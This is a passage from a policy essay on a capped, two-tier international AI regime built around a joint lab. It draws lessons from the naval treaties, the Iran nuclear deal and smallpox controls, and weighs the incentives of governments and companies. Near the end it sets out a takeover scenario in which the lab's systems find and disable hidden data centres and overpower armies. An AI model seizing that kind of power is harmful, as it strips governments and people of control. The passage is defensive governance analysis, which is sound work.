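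The way the treaty measured tonnage also affected ship designs. It counted a ship's weight with its crew, weapons and ammunition but without its fuel, so designers could add fuel without using up the limit but had to save weight on everything else. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers secretly exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by a tenth or more. The treaty required countries to tell each other the dimensions of their new capital ships and carriers, but it provided no inspectors to check any ship.

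Aircraft carriers turned out to matter more than any of these ships, and within 20 years of the treaty they had replaced battleships as the most powerful ships at sea. In 1922 they were so new that the treaty classed all existing ones as "experimental". It limited carriers too, but let each country convert two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, both of which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

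### The London treaties and Japan's exit

In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan set totals for the ships that the Washington treaty had left unlimited in number. The treaty text, published by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, gives Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage in cruisers with large guns, about 70 per cent in other cruisers and in destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. Some of the limits were above what countries already had, according to *The London Naval Conference*, an article by Eden Camp, a British museum. The United States started a building programme to fill its cruiser allowance.

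Designers found ways around the new limits as well. The treaty separated cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches from those with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan gave its *Mogami* class fifteen 6.1-inch guns, then replaced them with 8-inch guns in 1939, after the treaty had expired. The treaty also exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan designed torpedo boats to fit under that limit and armed them so heavily that one capsized in 1934.

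France and Italy did not accept the new totals, which worried the three countries that did. The treaty therefore had an escalator clause. If one of the three decided that an outsider's new ships threatened its security, it could announce an increase in its own tonnage and start building without anyone's approval. The other two could then increase theirs in proportion.

Japan ended the system because it wanted equality with the United States and Britain. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and one country's notice was enough to end the treaty for all five. The 1930 treaty was due to expire on the same day, at the end of 1936, and Japan walked out of the talks on a replacement.

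The replacement treaty (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) at first bound only the United States, Britain and France, and it did not limit total fleet size. It cut the maximum battleship gun size to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 if any of the Washington powers had not agreed to it by April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit rose.

The limit of 35,000 tons was harder to change. If an outsider built a larger ship, a party could exceed the limit too, after giving its reasons and consulting the others for three months. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the increase was not automatic and took some diplomacy. In 1938 the parties settled on 45,000 tons. They were guessing, because Japan, which was already building the *Yamato* of about 64,000 tons, refused to disclose its plans.

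Britain had meanwhile raised Germany's naval limit after Germany broke it. The 1919 peace treaty kept Germany's navy very small and banned submarines. In 1935 Germany began building submarines anyway, and Britain agreed to let it have a navy 35 per cent as large as Britain's. Naval Gazing (2019) notes that Germany had started work on a new battleship before the two governments signed.

The battleship limits still did much of what the negotiators wanted. They lasted more than 13 years and prevented a very expensive race in the ships they covered. But they didn't prevent competition between navies, and they couldn't restrain a country that was no longer willing to accept a lower limit than its rivals.

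### How the Iran agreement aimed at a year

The 2015 agreement between Iran, six other countries and the European Union was designed around how long Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Power stations typically use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and bombs use about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. In early 2015 Iran would have needed two to three months to make enough for a bomb, according to figures quoted by USIP, an American peace institute. The White House wanted to raise that to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years.

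The detailed limits are in EEAS's *Annex I*, the part of the agreement on nuclear measures, published by the European Union's diplomatic service.

| What the agreement restricted | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest model, the IR-1 | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms, as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
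| Places where Iran could enrich | One site, Natanz | 15 years |

A rough calculation shows how the limits fit together. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Enriching natural uranium to make enough for one bomb takes about 5,400 units. An IR-1 does a little less than one unit a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,500. Producing the permitted stockpile has already taken about 900 units, which Iran would not have to repeat:

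breakout time = (5,400 − 900) ÷ 4,500 = 1 year

Every limit in the calculation depends on the others. With a much larger stockpile, Iran would have started with most of the enrichment work already done. If each centrifuge had been five times as productive, the same number of machines would have needed only about ten weeks. The agreement therefore stopped Iran from using its more productive centrifuges to produce enriched uranium, and restricted how many it could test. For ten years, Iran needed approval even to build a prototype of a new centrifuge.

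That approval came from the Joint Commission, in which Iran, the six countries and the European Union had one seat each. The commission also handled disputes over access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree within 14 days, the commission had a week to advise on a solution, and Iran then had three days to comply. Five of the eight members could decide what to advise, so Iran, Russia and China together could not have blocked a decision.

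Iran carried out the main reductions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that it gave up 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* notes that the agreement does not explicitly require a one-year breakout time. The negotiators used that goal to set numerical limits, but put only the limits in the text. If the limits had stopped providing a year's warning, nobody could have cited the text to demand lower ones.

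### Expiry dates, withdrawal and war

The limits would have loosened on a known schedule. From the end of the eighth year, Iran would have been allowed to make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced models, without their rotors, the parts that spin. After the tenth year, it could have made complete machines. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the first period ended. According to the Congressional Research Service, breakout time would start to decline in January 2026.

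The agreement did not last that long. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was complying, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Iran began to expand its programme a year later. By 2025 it had exceeded the limits on centrifuges, enrichment and stockpile, and the American government thought Iran might need as little as a week to make enough material for a bomb. Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants, though, and would have noticed an attempt to do so.

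Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and United Nations sanctions came back into force later that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* describes the agreement as effectively dead. A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that the two sides reached a ceasefire in April and that a memorandum in June gave them until 17 August to settle the nuclear dispute. A draft of the memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

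The two sides missed the August deadline. On 12 November President Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). In early December Iran's foreign minister was still offering to negotiate if the Americans were sincere.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, leaving it with far fewer working centrifuges than in early 2025. It also ended most inspections, so outsiders know much less about what Iran is doing. By the last count, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors haven't been able to check this stockpile since June 2025. They have also never visited a newer enrichment plant at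 Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA said in a November report that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

### Two laboratories and a fifth of a genome

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The last person to die of it, Janet Parker, had caught it in 1978 at a British medical school where a laboratory kept the virus. Dozens of laboratories then destroyed their stocks or handed them over. Since the 1980s WHO has authorised only two to keep live virus, one run by the American government in Atlanta and one in Russia, now at Koltsovo in Siberia.

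This is a two-tier regime with shared rules but no shared laboratory. WHO approves the research at both sites and inspects them for safety. Any other institution may hold at most 20 per cent of the virus's genome at a time. WHO's expert advisers set that limit in the 1990s. They seem to have chosen a round number with a wide safety margin, since a fifth of the genome is far too little to make a working virus but still useful for tasks such as developing diagnostic tests. WHO can change the limit without negotiating a treaty, but it relies on governments to enforce it.

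Neither part of the regime worked quite as intended. The exception for the two laboratories was supposed to be temporary. WHO's member states recommended destroying the last stocks by June 1999, but they have put it off ever since, mainly because the United States and Russia want to keep the virus for research on vaccines and drugs. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union also abused its position by secretly producing smallpox as a weapon while it helped lead the campaign against the disease. In 2014, staff clearing out a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials of the virus, so even a government that supported the rule had not known where all its samples were.

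The smallpox genome created a different problem. Scientists published the complete sequence in the 1990s, partly so that governments could destroy the virus without losing the knowledge. The sequence was of little use to anyone who wanted the virus until companies learned to make long pieces of DNA to order. In 2016 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, told WHO's advisers that his team had used DNA bought from a commercial supplier to make horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to be dangerous to people. The work reportedly cost about $100,000.

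Evans did not break the 20 per cent limit, because horsepox is a different virus. But his work suggested that somebody could eventually make smallpox without getting a sample from either laboratory. Guarding the stocks in those laboratories would not prevent this, so much of the responsibility for prevention has passed to the companies that sell DNA, many of which check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Evans defended the project as a step towards a better vaccine, while critics thought he should not have shown that such a virus could be made.

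### Lessons for a compute cap

Companies would probably treat a compute cap as a target, as navies did with the 10,000-ton limit. They would use their full allowance and compete in whatever the cap left out, such as better data, longer reasoning or more copies of each model. The authority could limit those too, but judging by the London treaties, companies would only look for ways around each new limit. A company could also prepare for the end of the rules, much as Japan did with the *Mogami* cruisers. It could train a model to just below the cap and have everything ready for a longer run, so that it could make the model much stronger as soon as the rules ended.

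The history of aircraft carriers suggests that limiting the most powerful technology of the day gives everyone a reason to invest in alternatives, one of which may turn out to be more powerful. If the next large advance in AI does not depend on huge training runs, a cap on them could bring it sooner. An authority would need the power to restrict a new approach within months. The Washington treaty, by contrast, provided for one conference on technical developments, eight years after it came into force.

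The Iran agreement offers a better way to set an AI cap than the naval treaties do. The naval powers based their limits on the fleets they already had, and AI companies would surely press for a cap just above their current models. The Iran agreement's negotiators started from how much warning they wanted and worked out a set of limits that would provide it. An AI treaty could do the same and also state the goal in its text, which the Iran agreement did not. The authority could then lower the cap to keep meeting that goal without asking governments to renegotiate the treaty.

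The restrictions on Iran's use of better centrifuges would be much harder to copy for AI. In effect, they made Iran use its oldest technology for ten years. Under a similar rule, capped developers would still be using 2026 training methods in 2036. If methods improved threefold a year elsewhere, capped developers would give up a roughly 59,000-fold gain over those ten years.

Fixed expiry dates are risky for AI too. If developers knew that the cap would end in five years, they could lawfully buy chips and build data centres to use once it ended, much as Iran could have stockpiled centrifuges without rotors. A cap that continued unless members voted to end it would give developers less reason to prepare.

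A two-tier regime has one advantage over the naval treaties. When an outsider built larger ships, treaty members could respond under the treaties only by building larger ships themselves. If an outsider exceeded a compute cap, the joint lab would already have stronger models, so members would not need to raise the cap for their own companies. That would work only if they trusted the lab to defend them, and it is hard to imagine Britain in 1936 trusting an international fleet with its defence.

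The naval limits and the Iranian limits each ended when a powerful country withdrew, although the other parties could still measure what they had agreed to limit. The smallpox rules have weakened without anybody leaving or breaking them. A compute cap could fail in either way. If it weakened as the smallpox rules have, cloud companies would have to refuse suspicious customers, as DNA suppliers do now. Their task would be harder, because a DNA supplier can compare an order with the genomes of known viruses, but no such list exists for dangerous training runs.

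## Who would accept the lower tier, and how the regime could end

Countries that could build frontier AI by themselves would give up the most under a cap. The US and Chinese governments, which matter most to a two-tier regime, therefore have the strongest reasons to refuse it.

### The United States

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would give up the chance to control AGI alone. It would also pay more than its share, because investors pay in proportion to their equity and a tenth of the equity apparently goes to other countries for free. If the other investors paid the same price per share, the United States would bear 58 per cent of the cost and receive 52 per cent of the profits.

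In return, MacAskill argues in the Forethought note, the United States could entrench its lead through a monopoly it largely controls. Allies would share the cost, send researchers and promise it first access to the newest chips. American scientists who were reluctant to work for a purely national project might join an international one and accept its strict security. The allies could also punish a refusal by withholding chips and the machines that make them, selling these to China instead, or closing their markets to American AI.

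MacAskill admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but he expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe that AGI is close and that superintelligence could soon follow. If American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity did, the project would appeal to them mainly as a way to share the cost. He thinks they are more likely to take this view than to expect an intelligence explosion, although the project is more likely to happen if they do expect one.

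Sharing the cost of frontier AI development has little appeal for a government while private investors are paying for it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

American policy also points away from a joint lab. In New Delhi in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to the news site Common Dreams. The title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* suggests that the government has since become more cautious about AI, but so far this caution has led it to seek more control for itself.

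Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June on AI in national security, which requires contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or substantially change a system without the government's approval. MacAskill's proposed kill switches would let the leaders of eight other countries turn off data centres on American soil. The US government is unlikely to give foreign leaders a power it denies its own suppliers, unless it fears losing control of AI more than sharing that control.

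### China

The most valuable thing MacAskill's draft offers China is probably the right to buy frontier chips, which American export controls now restrict. China would have to give up independent work above the cap, and it would gain very little power. Even if it bought all the equity on sale and every other country outside the founding nine voted with it, together they would have 33 per cent of the votes, just short of the third needed to block a major decision.

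Friedman writes that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment, while Washington probably wouldn't accept one that let China catch up. Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers of superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

China might also see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that China leads the United States in electricity, batteries and industrial robots, and casts doubt on whether a rising power would accept such an invasive agreement to avoid falling behind. One of Plan A's writers at AI Futures Project replied that whichever side is falling behind will want a deal more. If so, the two countries may seldom want one at the same time.

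Some American sceptics have the opposite worry, that China would sign eagerly because the rules would bind mainly Americans. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the rule of law would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would excuse Chinese companies. China is also behind in models and chips, so slowing everyone else down would help it. They want the United States to deny China advanced technology and develop AI as quickly as possible.

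Unequal compliance is a serious risk, and the critics would be right to object to a treaty without inspections inside China. But they also say that computing time, weights and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", even though their own policy would require governments to track chips through resellers and cloud companies around the world. A treaty could at least put inspectors in Chinese data centres.

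The argument about catching up applies best to a universal ban, which would stop the leader while others closed the gap. In a two-tier regime, an American-led lab would keep advancing, so China would gain much less unless it cheated or owned a large part of the lab.

Chinese institutions have suggested cooperation that falls far short of letting an American-led lab limit what Chinese companies may build. An article on China-US Focus criticizes alliances for making rules without China, and proposes exchanging information about AI accidents and setting up channels for use in a crisis. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. The center urges the two countries to work together on both developing and governing AI.

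### Allies that supply the chips

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would give up some sales to countries outside the agreement and any hope of a frontier programme of their own. Together with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, they would own 15 per cent of the project, an average of just under 2 per cent each.

The power to stop the United States matters more to the allies than the equity does. The kill switches would give them some of that power, and the founders' veto in MacAskill's main proposal would also let any four allies block a major decision. They would be unwise to sign the draft treaty without that veto.

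They already know what dependence on American models can mean. According to Fudan University's account, on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that export controls now covered two of its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside it. Anthropic switched the models off worldwide and began talks on restoring access. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, describes "a major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI policy.

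A treaty right to use the joint lab's models would be more secure than access that one government can withdraw by letter. MacAskill suggests that, to get this right, a small group of democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States. Otherwise the Americans could make each country a separate offer, or put pressure on it through trade and defence. Japan, South Korea and Germany all host American troops, so threatening to cut off chips would be risky for them too. Like the allies in Belfield's partnership, they would lose leverage as the project succeeded.

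Taiwan would get the least attractive deal of any chip supplier. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, but as a non-founder it would have no kill switch and no part of the encryption key. The draft promises that AI will not be used to violate "any country's national sovereignty". China does not recognise Taiwan as a country, so Taiwan would want a much more explicit promise.

### Countries without a frontier lab

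Most countries could not afford to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, so a cap at that level would take little from them. Being unable to buy frontier chips would hurt them more.

Countries in good standing share a tenth of the equity. Suppose the project makes a profit of $1 trillion in a year (an invented figure) and every country qualifies. India would receive about $9 billion, or $6 per person. Iceland would receive about $260 million, or $650 per person, because half of that tenth is divided equally between countries.

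India, the world's most populous country, would hold about 0.9 per cent of the equity. A seat on the project's board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so India would have to buy more equity to get one. It is also unclear whether the free shares carry votes, because the draft allocates votes by equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

Many of these countries would probably accept anyway, since the alternative is to use whatever American and Chinese companies choose to sell or give away. Agreement would matter most from countries that have cheap electricity and could host data centres for a company trying to avoid the cap.

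### The companies

A company that accepted the cap would give up the business its valuation depends on. A company confident of winning the contract to build AGI for MacAskill's project might still support the plan, but its competitors would have strong reason to oppose it because the contract would strengthen a rival.

Even the company that won the joint lab's contract might hesitate, because it would not own the models or have the right to decide how members used them. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms allowing any lawful use of its models. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later blocked the label.

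OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for limits on the pace of AI, but a company can much more easily accept limits on every leading company than another lab's exclusive right to develop frontier AI. Their employees may be more receptive. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier labs signed a letter asking for the capacity to pace AI research. The letter does not bind their employers, but companies cannot race without people like these, and a joint lab would need to hire them.

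### What governments and companies have agreed to

President Trump called the White House accord of September 2026 "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules, and Basu reports that its one-page text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump vowed on the day of the signing not to "stifle" AI. Anthropic's Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

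Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham had already offered Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement.

| Document | Status | What it contains |
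|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia; voluntary | Four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight |
| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | British proposal to the G20 | People can monitor and stop AI; developers disclose risks and incidents; independent experts check them; AI serves the public |
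| Chinese action plan, July 2025 | Chinese proposal, with a new World AI Cooperation Organization | International cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Request from over 1,300 people | Capacity to pace AI research |

None of these would create a joint lab or reserve frontier development for one. The British plan comes closest to a common safety standard, and even that plan faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. The institutions it would create, such as shared testing standards and independent checks, would be useful to a two-tier regime later, but governments can agree to all of them without accepting a lower tier.

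### The fairness objection

A cap would legally protect what would otherwise be a temporary lead. The countries that reached the frontier first would own most of the only lab allowed to go further, and other countries could no longer try to catch up. States without nuclear weapons have similar grievances about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MacAskill concedes that his founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

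He compares it with a world in which the United States dominates AI alone. That comparison is persuasive for a country that could never have built frontier AI, though less so for France, which has its own AI companies but is not a founder.

Wider voting rights would help, though the United States would be very unlikely to join a lab that gave every country an equal vote. A double majority might be acceptable, under which the lab could change the cap only if most member countries and the owners of most of the equity agreed. The United States could still block a change but could no longer make one alone. The same rule would make it harder to lower the cap in time, so a treaty would also need to include automatic cuts to the cap.

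The draft's promises to non-members are too vague to guarantee them benefits. A better treaty would fix the percentages, name a court to settle disputes and require the lab to offer each model to non-members within a set time. It could also place copies of older, safer models in several countries, so that no single government could cut everyone off. More copies would give thieves more targets, but a stolen copy of an old model would do less damage.

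These guarantees depend on the lab still honouring them once it is far more powerful than the countries they protect. So when the arrangement ends and what the lab can do by then matter as much as the initial terms.

### How long the regime is meant to last

MacAskill's treaty is explicitly temporary. Members must make permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The draft does not explain what happens to the cap if they miss that deadline.

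Intelsat, the model for the plan, is a somewhat encouraging precedent because the United States lost its majority of the votes. It held about 61 per cent under the interim agreement of 1964, but the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped each member at 40 per cent. However, Intelsat's other members had become more important as they used more of the satellites, whereas the joint lab's smaller members might have less to bargain with after AGI than when they joined.

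The five years might also start too late. The lab could have AI that was better than any human researcher for some time before that AI met MacAskill's demanding definition of AGI, which an expert committee would apply if necessary. If the economy doubled every year, as in the most dramatic case he considers, it would be 32 times as large when the five years ended, and the lab would have transformed the world before the negotiators divided it.

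*A Narrow Path* proposes 20 years without superintelligence. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year, a training run that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take one H100 about 12 minutes by the end of that period. Progress would surely hit some limit before then, but no cap on compute could last 20 years unless governments also slowed research.

According to Friedman, Plan A's team estimates that its own deal has about a 48 per cent chance of failing or seriously weakening within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6 per cent a year, and a similar regime would have a 27 per cent chance of lasting 20 years without failing or seriously weakening. The real risk would vary from year to year and probably be highest when one side thought it was about to gain a decisive advantage.

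### Four ways it could end

The regime could end most gently if the cap rose until it reached the joint lab's level. This cannot happen while the lab's training runs grow faster than the cap. If the lab stopped scaling up when its runs were 100 times the cap, and the cap then doubled every year, the two tiers would merge in just under seven years. That would be a success if the lab had used the time to learn how to make such models safe and other developers had adopted its methods, but a failure if governments had simply given in to companies that wanted to build bigger models.

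The joint lab could also absorb the other developers. If the authority kept lowering the cap to offset better methods, capped developers' models would stay about as capable as before while the lab's improved. Their customers and researchers would gradually leave. Belfield's partnership is meant to take over the remaining projects, but in MacAskill's design the lab could absorb them without anyone choosing that outcome. Members could resist by making the lab sell its models only through capped developers, which would compete to build products on them, but the lab would still control the underlying technology.

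Third, the lab's systems could become powerful enough to enforce the order themselves. They might find hidden data centres, disable them with cyberattacks and defeat any army that tried to protect them. This would largely solve the problem of cheating, but the lab would no longer need anyone's consent. AI Futures Project warns that if a company aligned superintelligence, a tiny group could briefly control the world's only army of such systems, and that some of the group's options would amount to taking over the world. The leaders of an international lab could end up in the same position.

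MacAskill's draft tries to prevent this through rules on how the AI behaves, which need two-thirds of the vote and should stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. But an AI loyal to the organisation would still serve a body in which the United States decides most questions with 52 per cent of the vote. Before the lab builds the systems, members would have to agree on what the systems may enforce and who can order them to stop. None of these rules would help if the lab failed to align the systems.

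Finally, members could leave. Friedman argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a country a reason to stay as its leaders, technology and relative power change. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and reversible concessions, backed by domestic laws that can survive an election. Countries could build trust this way before accepting anything as demanding as a cap.

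The lab's success could make leaving the regime more attractive. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A asked what would keep the United States and China in a deal if both knew how to build superintelligence efficiently, since either could do so in secret. A joint lab would employ scientists from many member countries, so several governments might learn such a method at once.

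A treaty would therefore need rules for departures, which MacAskill's draft lacks. The rules would have to settle whether a departing country keeps its chips, what its scientists may do at home, and what happens to its part of the encryption key. If four of the nine founders left with their parts, the remaining five would fall short of the two-thirds needed to unlock the weights. The lab could not use its stored models, and the countries that left would be free to build their own.
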